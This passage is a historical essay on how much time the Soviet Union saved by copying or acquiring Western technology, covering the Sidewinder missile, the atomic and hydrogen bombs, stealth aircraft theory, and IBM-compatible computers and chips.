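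Taiwanese pilots fired Sidewinders at a formation of MiGs whose pilots did not know such a weapon existed. Amusing Planet's *How The Soviets Stole And Copied The American Sidewinder Missile* (2024) dates the fight to 24 September. Young dates it to 22 September and puts the Chinese losses at four to six aircraft.

### The missile in the MiG

The usual story is that one Sidewinder hit a MiG-17, failed to explode and stuck in the plane's fuselage. The pilot flew home with it, and technicians removed the missile and passed it to the Soviets. STRASAM, a defence website, gives the most detailed account, and We Are The Mighty dates the incident to 28 September. Both are popular retellings written decades later.

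The story is possible, since fuses do fail, but it isn't needed to explain how China got a Sidewinder. Young gives the early missile a kill rate of about 60% in tests and combat, so many must have missed, and some could have come down on land intact.

Nikita Khrushchev, then the Soviet leader, gave a simpler account in his memoirs. He recalled that an American missile had fallen in China without exploding, that the Chinese were slow to hand it over, and that part of its guidance system was missing when it arrived. Khrushchev had quarrelled bitterly with Mao by the time he wrote this and had reason to make the Chinese look difficult. Still, his account is first-hand on the main point, that a missile reached Soviet engineers from China. How it landed there is much less certain, and the MiG story is unproven.

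Soviet engineers may also have had documents. Young writes that the North Vietnamese air force later knew the Sidewinder's full specifications through "Russian espionage". The American sociologist Ron Westrum, in his history of the missile, says a Swedish air force colonel, Stig Wennerström, gave Moscow the plans. If so, the Sidewinder is weaker evidence of how much engineers can learn from an object without drawings.

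### A simple design to copy

The K-13, the Soviet copy of the Sidewinder, entered service in 1960, about two years after the fighting over the Taiwan Strait. The US Navy had taken nearly three years to get the Sidewinder from its first successful firing onto carriers.

The Sidewinder was easy to copy for some of the same reasons that it had been cheap to develop. It had few parts, many of them ordinary. It was also modular, with sections that each had their own job and fitted together simply. Different teams could study the sections separately, and a fault in one did not force the engineers to redesign the rest. The Soviet Union also did not have to copy an American fighter to use the missile. The B-29 was harder to copy because thousands of its parts depended on one another, which is why Stalin had feared even a single change.

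Soviet engineers valued the Sidewinder for what it taught them about design as well as for its use as a weapon. Gennady Sokolovsky, later chief engineer of the Vympel missile bureau, compared it to a university course in building missiles and said it had changed how his colleagues approached later ones. He was speaking decades afterward and did not estimate how much time it saved. But his account is unusual because it comes from the side that received the technology, and a Soviet missile designer had little reason to exaggerate his debt to the Americans.

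Enemy pilots can also use what is learned from a captured missile to evade it. During the Vietnam War, North Vietnamese pilots who saw a Sidewinder launch regularly turned too sharply for it to follow. By late 1968 its kill rate had fallen to between 10% and 15%. Young attributes this partly to knowledge of the missile, but also to heat from the ground, rough handling, and American crews who fired from the wrong positions because they lacked proper training.

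### What each copy saved

For the bomber, the only dated estimate comes from Ingenium's *An American in Moscow*, an article by a historian at Canada's national science museums. He writes that Soviet commanders knew a heavy bomber of their own would not enter service until the early 1950s. He does not name a source for this. If "early 1950s" means 1951 to 1953, and the Tu-4 entered service in 1949, then:

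time saved = 1951 to 1953 − 1949 = two to four years

The true figure could be lower, because project 64 might have moved faster with 900 organisations working on it. It could also be higher, if the missing equipment had delayed the project longer than anyone expected. The arrival of the Tu-16 in 1954 doesn't show which is right, because Tupolev's bureau also designed that aircraft, after learning a great deal from the Tu-4.

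The evidence supports only a rough guess at how much time the Soviet Union saved by copying the Sidewinder. It was already developing a much heavier missile, the K-8, which had a heat-seeking version and entered service in the early 1960s. The K-13, the Soviet copy of the Sidewinder, may therefore have given it a heat-seeking missile only a year or two sooner. Copying probably saved more time on a missile light enough for a small fighter such as the MiG-21, but how much more is unclear.

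| | B-29 and Tu-4 | Sidewinder and K-13 |
|---|---|---|
| Original entered service | 1944 | 1956 |
| Copy entered service | 1949 | 1960 |
| Copy's delay behind the original | about 5 years | about 4 years |
| Rough time saved | 2 to 4 years | perhaps 1 to 2 years, more for a light missile |

Boeing had a jet bomber flying more than a year before Soviet regiments had the Tu-4 in any numbers. The B-47 first flew in December 1947, seven months after the Tu-4's first flight.

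The Sidewinder's makers took longer to improve on the model that was copied. The K-13 reproduced the first Sidewinder, which worked best from behind a target and at high altitude, and the Americans were still struggling with that model's faults in Vietnam several years later. The Navy improved the missile in stages. The AIM-9L, which entered production in 1976, was the first version a pilot could fire at an enemy from any direction, including head-on.

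## Published science in the Soviet bomb and American stealth aircraft

Soviet engineers could take measurements from the captured B-29s and Sidewinders, but sometimes a rival has only published papers. The Soviet atomic bomb's builders had both papers and secrets, so the two can be compared. They read American and British publications, received stolen documents from spies, and found uranium in defeated Germany. Stealth aircraft are the reverse case, in which an American company used a Soviet book.

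### Fission papers before 1941

German chemists discovered fission, the splitting of heavy atoms such as uranium, in 1938. Physicists in several countries soon asked whether each splitting atom could set off others in a chain reaction. A controlled chain reaction would run a reactor, and an explosive one would make a bomb. In Leningrad, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton published papers on the conditions for both.

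A paper by Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee physicist in England, particularly helped the Soviet physicists Zeldovich and Khariton. It gave a way to calculate the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. Peierls later wrote that he had wondered whether to publish it. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, the leading Western historian of the Soviet bomb, said that Zeldovich and Khariton used the paper to work out that a bomb would need kilograms of material, not tons. Peierls and a colleague in Birmingham had built on the same paper to reach the same conclusion, and their memo started the British bomb project. The Soviet calculation never appeared in print because Germany invaded in June 1941 and most of the physicists left for other war work.

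Historians disagree about how good these physicists were. According to Time's *Russian Manhattan Project*, a team at the American research institute RAND read the Soviet papers of 1939 and 1940 and judged that Soviet nuclear physics then matched any other country's. A 1995 review of Holloway's history in the New York Review of Books called the field "not very strong", because discoveries came so fast in the West and news of them reached Soviet laboratories late. But the Soviet Union clearly had people who could make use of a foreign paper. Both articles credit Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak with discovering in 1940 that uranium atoms sometimes split spontaneously, an effect American experimenters had looked for and missed.

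### The Smyth Report

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government released *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, a book by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth about how the country had made the atomic bomb. Smyth called the book "neither a documented official history nor a technical treatise for experts" and warned that secrecy had kept many interesting developments out.

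General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, wanted a published text that would set the limit on what anyone could say about it. The report described which methods of producing bomb material had worked and roughly how, which Groves thought foreigners could learn from the newspapers anyway. It contained little about chemistry, metallurgy or engineering, and did not explain how the plutonium bomb worked.

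Some critics thought Groves was guarding the wrong things, since a country that knew the general route would discover the details along the way. The physicist Leo Szilard complained that the Smyth Report "clearly indicates the road" for every country that wanted a bomb. Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues recount his complaint in *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race* (2011), a set of reviews of a book by the historian Michael Gordin.

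The Soviet government soon published a Russian translation. The US Army's first edition, of about 1,000 copies, included a sentence saying that an unforeseen effect had nearly stopped the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, from working. Princeton University Press's September edition omitted the sentence. The Russian translators worked mainly from the Princeton edition, yet their version includes the missing sentence word for word. The American physicist Arnold Kramish noticed this in 1948 and concluded that a Soviet expert had studied the report in great detail. Deleting the sentence may have drawn attention to it, and the British edition had kept it anyway.

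The translation circulated widely. The future novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn read a copy in a labour camp and then lectured on it to fellow prisoners in a Moscow jail. One of them was the geneticist Nikolai Timofeev-Ressovsky, an authority on the biological effects of radiation. He had been in prison for a year and had heard nothing of the bomb, but according to Solzhenitsyn, he could fill in some of what Solzhenitsyn had forgotten.

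The report probably helped the Soviet bomb project most in choosing between methods. According to The New York Review of Books, Soviet scientists used both the report and secret information to make that choice. This may not have saved much work, because after Hiroshima the Soviet Union, like the United States, pursued every method of making bomb material at once. Everyone on the project could read the published report, however, which was an advantage over stolen documents. Barton Bernstein, one of the reviewers in Schweber and colleagues, thought it still unclear how much the report had sped up the Soviet bomb, since so much of the project's history remains secret.

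### What Klaus Fuchs added

Fuchs, a German-born physicist and communist, worked on the British bomb project and then, from 1944, at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995) reports that he gave Soviet intelligence a sketch of the plutonium bomb with its components and important dimensions. This was much closer to a set of drawings than to a published idea. He also reported a property of plutonium that would make the simpler of the two American bomb designs fail with that material. Soviet physicists could not have measured this property because they had no plutonium.

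At least three other people spied for Moscow at Los Alamos, but *Oscar Seborer* (Carr, 2020), a study by a historian at the laboratory, ranks Fuchs as by far the most damaging. Two of the others were junior technicians who knew about a few components. Fuchs attended meetings across the laboratory and had helped design a plant for enriching uranium. After the Cold War, Khariton, who had led the Soviet bomb's design, wrote that the whole Soviet people should be grateful to Fuchs.

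The Soviet project could not use this material freely. Beria suspected it was a trick to make the Soviet Union waste money. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, could show the documents to almost nobody, so he offered suggestions based on them in meetings and seminars. His colleagues admired his intuition, then did the research themselves. Khariton's team, which did see a description of the bomb, checked everything in it. Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov chose to copy the American design because they were under pressure to work quickly.

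### How much time the spies saved

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Carnegie Quarterly, in its account of Holloway's book, reports that on the best estimates it could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American bomb. Taking the middle of each year:

time saved = mid-1951 or mid-1952 − August 1949 = about two to three years

Holloway's reasoning starts with the Soviet physicists, whose work in 1939–41 had gone a long way towards establishing the conditions for an explosive chain reaction. They later developed a hydrogen bomb without American secrets. His dates also fit the September 1951 test of an atomic bomb that Soviet designers had developed themselves, though by then they had the experience of building the copy.

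Other estimates are lower. Flerov, who worked on the bomb, said the spies had saved "maybe one or two years at most", according to Salon's *The Spy Who Changed Everything* (2017). He reasoned that Soviet scientists still had to work everything out and make the reactors, plutonium and explosives at home. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a recent estimate that Fuchs alone saved six months to two years.

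Soviet scientists had a motive to keep the number small. In the 1990s former intelligence officers claimed credit for the bomb, and the angry scientists published secret records to show their own contribution. They did admit that the intelligence had kept them from pursuing approaches that would have failed. Kurchatov had similarly written in a wartime letter, when he had no public reputation to defend, that espionage had let the project bypass many laborious stages of the problem.

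Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, doubts that anyone can estimate the saving reliably, because the Soviet scientists repeated all the work independently. He also points out that most of the labour in making a bomb goes into producing the material, and that the Soviets had to work out most of that themselves.

American forecasts are a poor substitute for these estimates. In the autumn of 1945 Groves gave figures of between five and 20 years. In 1946 the CIA expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953, and by July 1948 it had settled on mid-1953 as the most probable date, which it repeated five days before the Soviet test. Its analysts could see very little of the Soviet project and didn't know about Fuchs. Reading their date as a forecast for a project without spies would put the time saved at nearly four years. But Kurchatov, who could see the whole project, had first promised a bomb for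 1947, so by his own schedule it was two years late.

The hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon triggered by an atomic bomb, helps show how much stolen ideas were worth. In 1948 Fuchs passed on an account of early American thinking about it. The Soviet leadership set up two groups to study such a weapon and gave the American material to the one under Zeldovich. The other group, which included Andrei Sakharov, didn't see it. The American idea was a dead end, and Sakharov came up with the design that the Soviet Union tested in August 1953.

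In November 1955 the Soviets tested a hydrogen bomb that worked on the same principle as the full-scale one the Americans had tested in November 1952. They were three years behind, compared with four for the atomic bomb, though their intelligence on the atomic bomb was far better. But by the time they built the hydrogen bomb they had other advantages, including working reactors and several years' experience.

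Public news seems to have done more than Fuchs's report to advance the Soviet hydrogen bomb project. After a conference in the summer of 1949, Soviet physicists recommended going ahead, but Beria did nothing. When President Truman announced the American project at the end of January 1950, Beria immediately asked for draft orders, and Stalin signed them within a month.

### Whether uranium set the pace

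A bomb needs both a design and enough material, so the slower of the two fixes the date:

date of the first bomb = the date the design is ready or the date there is enough plutonium, whichever is later

Stolen design information saves time only if the design would otherwise have been the last part of the bomb to be ready. Some evidence suggests that, even without the stolen information, the Soviets would have finished the design before they had enough fissile material.

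When Germany invaded in 1941, the Soviet Union had no significant uranium mining and had found no promising deposits, according to Physics Today's *Soviet uranium boosters*. In August 1945 it still did not know where the uranium for a bomb would come from. According to a top-secret assessment of what Moscow might gain from French nuclear research, reproduced by History Commons, the main limits on the Soviet programme were the shortage of uranium and the difficulty of building large plants, and knowing about French laboratory work would not help much with either.

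Shortly after Germany's surrender, Khariton and a colleague searched the country for uranium and found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in the town of Neustadt. Khariton later told Holloway that, according to Kurchatov, the find saved a year in building the first experimental Soviet reactor. That reactor started in December 1946, four years after the first American one. If Kurchatov was right, and a year's delay to the reactor would have delayed the bomb by as much, the uranium saved about as much time as the lower estimates give for all the spies.

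The larger supply of uranium came from mines in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. By 1951 the project employed over 600,000 people, according to official figures that Holloway gave the Atomic Heritage Foundation. About 200,000 of them were mining uranium in Eastern Europe, and more than 100,000 were prospecting or mining in the Soviet Union. The first reactor for making plutonium started in June 1948, then had to shut down for a long repair. The bomb test came 14 months after the reactor first started.

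The timing suggests that plutonium was the last thing to arrive. If so, Fuchs's drawings saved less time than his reputation implies, though they may still have saved some, since the design might not have been ready in 1949 without them. The Soviets also learned about producing fissile material from both Fuchs and the Smyth Report.

Groves had hoped that a shortage of uranium would hold the Soviets back for much longer. In December 1945 he claimed that the United States controlled about 90% of the world's uranium and thorium, another nuclear fuel. But few countries had ever searched for uranium seriously, and once the Soviet Union did, it eventually found as much as it needed.

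### What silence concealed and revealed

Physicists in the United States began keeping their results secret before the Manhattan Project existed. Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In 1940 he and Enrico Fermi measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons, the particles that carry a chain reaction from one atom to the next. A reactor using natural uranium needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many, and they found that graphite was suitable. Fermi wanted to publish the measurement, but Szilard objected and they kept it secret.

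German physicists were considering the same materials. Werner Heisenberg had begun comparing graphite with heavy water by late 1939, according to Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*. In early 1941 Walther Bothe measured graphite in Heidelberg and found that it absorbed too many neutrons, probably because his sample was impure. The German project chose heavy water, which it could get in quantity only from a plant in occupied Norway, and the Allies sabotaged and bombed the plant. Fermi's graphite reactor sustained a chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942, which no German reactor ever did.

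If Fermi had published, Bothe would have had good reason to suspect his own sample. The silence therefore probably helped, but its effect is easy to exaggerate. The historian Mark Walker has pointed out that another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, identified the impurities, but army officials still preferred heavy water because pure graphite would cost too much. Germany also decided in 1942 not to attempt a bomb on an industrial scale. Heisenberg named a very small sum when the armaments minister asked what he needed.

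After an American journal published the Soviet physicist Flerov's work on spontaneous fission, he looked for responses and found none. He then noticed that American papers on nuclear physics had stopped appearing. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and called the silence "the best sign of what kind of burning work is going on" abroad. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin, urging him to restart nuclear research.

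Flerov had guessed correctly, but his letter may not have changed much. A British report concluding that a bomb was feasible had reached Moscow in the autumn of 1941, almost certainly from the spy John Cairncross. Beria distrusted it, and for months nobody acted. Intelligence about German work also arrived, and in September 1942 Stalin ordered a research project, which remained small until Hiroshima. Flerov could infer from the disappearance of the papers that a secret existed, but without the results he could not have saved the project any laboratory work.

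Groves faced a similar problem when Kurchatov asked the United States for eight tons each of uranium oxide and uranium salts under the Lend-Lease aid programme. Sending the material might help the Soviets build a bomb, but refusing might reveal that the Americans were building one. Groves sent 1,000 pounds of salts and two pounds of metal. Schweber and colleagues recount that the shipment helped Kurchatov's experiments but did not hide the Manhattan Project from Stalin, who already knew about it.

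### Ufimtsev's theory and the F-117

In 1962 Pyotr Ufimtsev, a physicist at a radio-engineering institute in Moscow, published *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction*. It gave a method for calculating how edges scatter radio waves. The US Air Force's Foreign Technology Division translated the book in 1971. In 1975 Denys Overholser, a radar specialist at Lockheed, used it in designing what became the F-117, the first operational aircraft built mainly to evade radar.

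A radar sends out radio waves and listens for the echo. An aircraft's radar cross-section is a measure of how strong an echo it returns. Reducing it brings slow rewards, because the distance at which a radar can detect an aircraft depends on the fourth root:

detection range ∝ (radar cross-section)^¼

To cut the range at which radar detects an aircraft to a tenth, designers must make its radar cross-section 10,000 times smaller. They then have to deal with faint reflections that would not matter on an ordinary aircraft, and it helps to calculate them before building anything.

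The existing method, called physical optics, treated each patch of an aircraft's skin as if it were part of an endless flat sheet. This works well for the strong, mirror-like reflection from a panel. It goes wrong near an edge, where the radar wave sets up extra electric currents. Ufimtsev worked out what those currents add:

scattered wave ≈ wave from the surfaces, treated as endless sheets + wave from the extra currents near the edges

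On a conventional aircraft, the radar return from the surfaces is usually much stronger than the return from the edges. But if designers tilt every flat panel so that its main reflection misses the radar, much of the remaining return comes from the edges.

Overholser proposed an aircraft made entirely of flat panels, so that a computer could calculate the echo from each panel and add the results. The computers of 1975 could not do this for a curved shape. He and Bill Schroeder, a retired Lockheed mathematician, produced a program called Echo 1 within weeks. A small test aircraft, Have Blue, flew in December 1977. The F-117 first flew in June 1981 and entered service in 1983, about 21 years after Ufimtsev's book.

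Ben Rich, who ran Lockheed's secret aircraft division, called Ufimtsev's theory the "Rosetta Stone breakthrough" for stealth in his 1994 memoir, *Skunk Works*. Rich was telling a good story nearly 20 years after the events, and he got the date of the Soviet publication wrong by about four years. But engineers at Northrop, a rival company, were just as keen. Kenneth Mitzner, who worked on Northrop's B-2 stealth bomber, recalled that he and a colleague used to sing "Go, Ufimtsev" to the tune of a college football song.

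Still, Ufimtsev had supplied only a way to calculate part of a radar echo. Lockheed supplied the flat panels, the program, the radar-absorbing coatings and the computerised controls that kept such an awkward shape in the air. American engineers also had another theory of edges, developed by the mathematician Joseph Keller in the 1950s, although it gave impossible, infinite answers in some directions. Without Ufimtsev, they could probably have managed with Keller's theory and more tests on models. The book may have saved Lockheed months or a few years, but it is unlikely to have saved a decade.

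The Soviet authorities had let Ufimtsev publish because they saw no military value in the work. After he went to teach in Los Angeles in 1990, he said that senior Soviet designers had taken no interest in his theory. They had less reason to be interested than the Pentagon did. Soviet air-defence missiles had shot down many American aircraft over Vietnam and American-built ones in the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, so the Pentagon urgently needed aircraft that radar could not see. In 1974 it began asking companies for designs. Lockheed's absorptive capacity included this customer, whose problem the theory could help to solve, as well as powerful computers and, once it had won the contract, plenty of money.

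### The Corson panel

While Lockheed was secretly building the F-117, American officials worried about what the Soviet Union was learning from American science. In January 1982 Admiral Bobby Inman, deputy director of central intelligence, warned scientists that Congress might restrict them unless they agreed to some review of their papers before publication. That August, speakers withdrew about 100 unclassified papers from an optics conference in San Diego because the Defense Department objected.

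The National Academy of Sciences asked a panel chaired by Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University, to investigate. The panel heard secret intelligence briefings and issued its report, *Scientific Communication and National Security*, in September 1982. It agreed that the Soviet Union had obtained a good deal of American technology of military value, but found that very little of it had come from universities and open scientific communication.

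The panel wanted most university research to stay open. It accepted limits short of classification only if a piece of work met all four of these conditions:

- the technology is developing rapidly, and basic science soon leads to applications;
- it has identifiable direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques;
- the Soviet Union would gain a significant military benefit in the near term;
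- the United States is the only source, or other friendly countries that have the information protect it equally well.

The finding is plausible, since papers lack most of the know-how that a recipient needs. It also suited the scientists, who wanted to publish, much as the Bucy report suited some of the industrialists who wrote it. But the method could miss ideas taken from journals, which are much harder to trace than smuggled machines or stolen manuals. A Soviet panel asking in 1982 what the Americans had gained from Soviet publications would have had no way to discover Echo 1. Even so, Ufimtsev's book would have failed at least the first of Corson's conditions, because 13 years passed before it was used in an aircraft design.

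Defence officials saw the issue as one of keeping a technological lead. Edith Martin, a deputy under secretary of defense, told Congress that the country was in "a technological race with our adversaries". *The Critical Technologies Approach* (Fogleman and Viator, 1990) describes the system that officials built on the Bucy report's advice. The system centred on a list of militarily critical technologies that ran to more than 700 pages, with 10,000 more of supporting documents. Most of this was secret, so scientists could not easily tell whether an idea was on the list. Officials had found military significance in Apple computers, dialysis machines and grain. Fogleman and Viator shared the officials' aim but thought the controls had already stifled research and would in time cause the United States to lose its lead.

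The law already gave scientists some protection. In *The Current Legal Basis for Controls on the "Export" of Technical Information* (1984), the Justice Department lawyers Cinquegrana and Shepherd distinguished research information, which adds to general understanding, from development information, which helps someone make a product. They explained that the main export rules required licences for much development information but not for research information, and exempted anything already public. They conceded that research with no apparent use might soon lead to a breakthrough, but thought it nearly impossible to control all the research that might. Atomic energy was an exception because its own law also covered research.

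President Reagan settled the matter in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189, under which the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". The government was to classify federally funded fundamental research at universities and laboratories if national security required control. Otherwise, it could restrict the work only where a statute provided for that.

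The directive defined fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, as distinct from industrial development, design and production. The definition therefore depends on how people normally treat a result, regardless of its likely value to a rival. Cinquegrana and Shepherd had already pointed out this difficulty in the export rules, which judged information by its setting even though its content was the reason for controlling it.

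## Western computers and chips copied by the Soviet Union

In the late 1960s, the Soviet Union and its allies decided to build a family of computers that could run programs written for IBM machines. Anyone can copy a program exactly, just as they can copy a file of AI model weights, but someone still has to manufacture the computer that runs it. The Soviet bloc had a working version of IBM's main software by 1973, then spent nearly 20 years struggling to make chips and disk drives that were good enough to use with it.

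### Why the bloc chose IBM

IBM announced its System/360 computers in 1964 and delivered the first in 1965. They came in several sizes but shared one architecture, the set of instructions and data formats that programs rely on, so a customer could move to a bigger model and keep using the same programs. Different companies can also build machines with the same architecture from different parts.

Most Soviet computers could not run each other's programs, and few programs existed. In January 1967 a commission under the mathematician Anatoly Dorodnitsyn recommended IBM's architecture for a new Soviet family of computers, so that they could use IBM's programs. In 1969 Dorodnitsyn told a state committee that the country's software was at about the American level of 1960, according to Przhijalkovskiy's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family* (Russian Virtual Computer Museum). The family's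 official name was the Unified System, but most people called it Ryad. Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland joined the project.

The Soviet Union chose to copy IBM over two alternatives. One was to build on the Ural computers that Bashir Rameev had designed in Penza. Malinovsky (2010), in *Pioneers of Soviet Computing*, writes that Rameev outlined a family of compatible machines a year and a half before IBM published anything similar. But the Urals were only partly compatible with one another and had few programs. In October 1967, Rameev and Viktor Glushkov, who ran a computing institute in Kiev, warned the radio industry ministry that copying IBM would mean building the computers of the 1970s to the standards of the early 1960s.

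The other alternative was a partnership with ICL, a British company whose System 4 resembled the System/360. ICL wanted an ally against IBM and offered full documentation, training for Soviet programmers and joint work on the next generation of machines. Rameev supported the partnership, as did Mikhail Sulim, the deputy minister in charge of computers, and Sergei Lebedev, the most admired Soviet computer designer.

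The two sides argued their cases at the ministry in December 1969, and Malinovsky prints Rameev's notes of the meeting. Sulim said that mastering IBM's operating system would take 700 people about three years, or 2,200 man-years, without IBM's help. His opponents replied that they had already prepared thousands of design documents for the IBM version, and that switching to ICL would delay them by one to two years. The East Germans were also well advanced with their own copy. The minister chose IBM, and Rameev and Sulim left the project.

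In *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers*, Levin says he thinks Malinovsky overstates the importance of this quarrel. He points out that the IBM and ICL designs were very similar, and says that the talks with ICL failed partly because the government did not provide the foreign currency in time. Levin had led the pilot project for Ryad, so he was defending his own work.

### Copying the software

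IBM had to supply manuals and programs to customers all over the world. Levin recalls that ordinary Soviet bookshops sold translations of the manuals. Soviet organisations that had legally bought IBM systems could take part in SHARE, a users' group that exchanged programs. The bloc also obtained System/360 computers secretly, according to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977). But CIA analysts concluded in *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) that published and proprietary documents helped the designers more than the machines did.

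How well a program transferred depended on how closely it was tied to the hardware. Application programs, which do jobs such as managing airline reservations, were the easiest to move. Many were written in standard languages such as FORTRAN, and the Soviets collected them in large numbers.

Operating systems were harder to copy. The ES-1040, the East German model in the Ryad series, could run an unmodified IBM operating system, but Hungarian engineers failed to run an IBM program on the smaller Soviet ES-1020. The Soviet versions kept IBM's commands in English, so some operators had to work with a dictionary beside them.

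The lowest level was microcode, which breaks each instruction into small steps for the circuits to carry out. IBM had timed its microcode for its own components, so it was practically useless on Soviet ones. Soviet engineers apparently tried to use it in the ES-1020 anyway, which may be why the first machines failed. They then had to write their own microcode for each model.

Western experts judged that the Soviet bloc took about as long to duplicate IBM's operating systems as IBM had taken to write them. CIA analysts blamed small differences in hardware, inexperience in testing large programs, and the boredom of young programmers who had to translate someone else's work. As with the B-29, copying saved time only if the Soviets would have taken longer than the Americans to do the work from scratch.

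They probably would have been. If Dorodnitsyn was right, Soviet software was nine years behind in 1969. IBM first shipped OS/360, its larger operating system, in 1966, and the bloc began supplying its version in 1973. Suppose that without copying, Soviet software had stayed nine years behind:

time saved = 1975 − 1973 = about two years

This is only a rough estimate, and it leaves out the users' difficulties, which continued long after 1973.

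### The lag, generation by generation

Planners seem to have expected the Soviet bloc to build 12,000 to 15,000 Ryads between 1971 and 1975, but it built about 1,700. Soviet factories could not make enough integrated circuits, and the armed forces had first pick of the good ones. The machines that were built had about a quarter of the memory their designers had planned.

East Germany was the most successful at copying Western computers. Its engineers took an IBM computer apart, measured it and analysed its circuits, and needed at least 7,000 man-years to reach a production prototype. The resulting computer was reliable, and it was not an exact copy, since CIA analysts later examined one of its circuit boards and could not match it to any Western board.

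The ES-1050, a large Soviet computer, did much worse. Western journals had praised circuit boards with many layers, and the ES-1050's designers used 12. American engineers seldom used more than four for similar circuits, because every extra layer meant more faulty boards. CIA analysts thought the Soviets might not have noticed that enthusiasm for these boards had faded. For long periods after installation, some ES-1050s barely worked.

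The table compares when IBM and the Soviet Union first had roughly equivalent machines. Most of the Soviet dates come from Przhijalkovskiy, who was Ryad's chief designer from 1977 to 1990, and from a 1991 study by Rameev that Malinovsky reproduces.

| Generation | IBM | Soviet Union | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryad-1 | System/360, 1965 | ES-1020, 1972 | 7 years |
| Ryad-2 | System/370, 1970–71 | ES-1035 and ES-1060, 1977–78 | about 7 years |
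| Ryad-3 | 3031, 1978 | ES-1046, 1984 | 6 years |
| Ryad-4 | System/370-XA, early 1980s | ES-1181, 1995 (one built) | 12 years or more |
| Personal computers | IBM PC, 1981 | ES-1840, 1986 | 5 years |

By this measure, the lag in large computers stayed at six or seven years for three generations and then grew sharply. But the equivalences are loose, because Rameev matched machines by their nominal speed and took no account of reliability, memory or disks. This makes some machines look almost level with IBM's. His figures put the ES-1045 only one year behind the IBM 3031, for example. The first Ryad-2 machines also shipped without the most important new feature they were meant to copy, virtual memory, which uses disk space to extend main memory.

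Soviet users were much further behind the West than the dates of new models suggest, because they kept old machines for years. In 1980 CIA analysts predicted that in the late 1980s the Soviet bloc would be using computers comparable to Western models of the early 1970s. Rameev's count of Soviet general-purpose computers at the start of 1989 shows that the prediction was about right. Roughly half were equivalent to Western machines from 1971 or earlier, and a quarter were ES-1022s, which he matched to an IBM model from 1965.

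### Copying chips

Most Soviet integrated circuits were based on Western originals, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). One example was the KR580IK80A, a modified version of Intel's 8080A microprocessor. The Soviets kept the "80A" from Intel's part number. Intel introduced the 8080 in 1974, and the Soviet version appeared by 1978.

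The Soviet Union also copied Texas Instruments' 7400 family of simple logic chips and its military version, the 5400. The copies, called series 155 and 133, went into the early Ryads. At first, the Soviet circuit diagrams were identical to the American ones. However, a transistor in this type of circuit can become saturated, which makes it slow to switch off. American manufacturers dealt with this by adding gold to exactly the right part of the chip, which a circuit diagram does not show. Soviet engineers added an extra transistor instead. The CIA's analysts judged from the final Soviet design that Soviet manufacturing technology was five to seven years behind.

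A Polish computer showed how much the chips mattered. Designers in Wrocław finished the ES-1032, a Ryad model with genuine Texas Instruments chips, in 1974. It was more than twice as fast as the Soviet ES-1022 of 1975, and its processor, memory and input-output channels fitted in one cabinet instead of three. Przhijalkovskiy writes that the Soviet copies of the chips performed half as well as the originals and that the more complex members of the family were missing. The two computers had the same architecture, so the architecture does not explain the difference. The chips explain only part of it, because the Poles also used better memory and circuit boards.

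By 1985 the Soviet Union was four to six years behind the United States in microprocessors, according to the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985). Many of its designs spread a processor over several simpler chips, probably because its factories had trouble making a whole processor on one. Western and Japanese companies shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Low output was itself a handicap, because manufacturers learn which production steps ruin chips by making very large numbers of them.

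Even buying a whole factory did not always help the Soviet Union. In 1976 a Japanese company delivered a plant in Yerevan for making plated-wire memory, a type that withstands radiation and was useful in missiles. The company itself stopped making plated-wire memory that same year. The plant could make 120 million bits a year, but it produced fewer than eight million in its first 18 months because Soviet metals were not pure enough.

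### Why complex chips were harder to copy

To copy a chip, engineers open it, photograph its layers through a microscope and trace the circuit. In the 1985 Defense Department report, US officials predicted that this would soon become much harder, for three reasons:

- Engineers would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections.
- They would have to understand how all the connections worked together, in order to adapt the design to their own factories and correct mistakes.
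- They would have to master complex manufacturing steps, which they could not simply read off the finished chip.

The 8080 had a few thousand transistors. Intel's 80386, released a month after the report, had 275,000. The officials expected each new copy to require better Western equipment and more time, and so expected the Soviet Union to fall further behind in microelectronics generally.

The Soviet Union was slow to adopt gate arrays in its large computers. These chips carry a standard grid of logic circuits that can be wired to suit each customer. The American company Amdahl and Japan's Fujitsu used them in IBM-compatible machines from 1976, but Soviet chip factories resisted making them because they saw no profit in producing hundreds of types in small numbers. Ryad's designers therefore had to split their third generation in two. They built the first half with older chips, and the second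 half never appeared. The first Ryad with gate arrays, the ES-1087, passed its tests in 1988, 12 years after the Amdahl and Fujitsu machines, but the factory assigned to produce it refused.

This fits the officials' prediction but only partly supports their reasoning. Ryad's designers knew what logic they wanted on their gate arrays and had no American chip to trace. They were waiting for factories able and willing to make the chips. Przhijalkovskiy also blames a minister who took away the institute's new chip department in May 1985, and the budget cuts that followed. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and production of the large machines ended in 1995.

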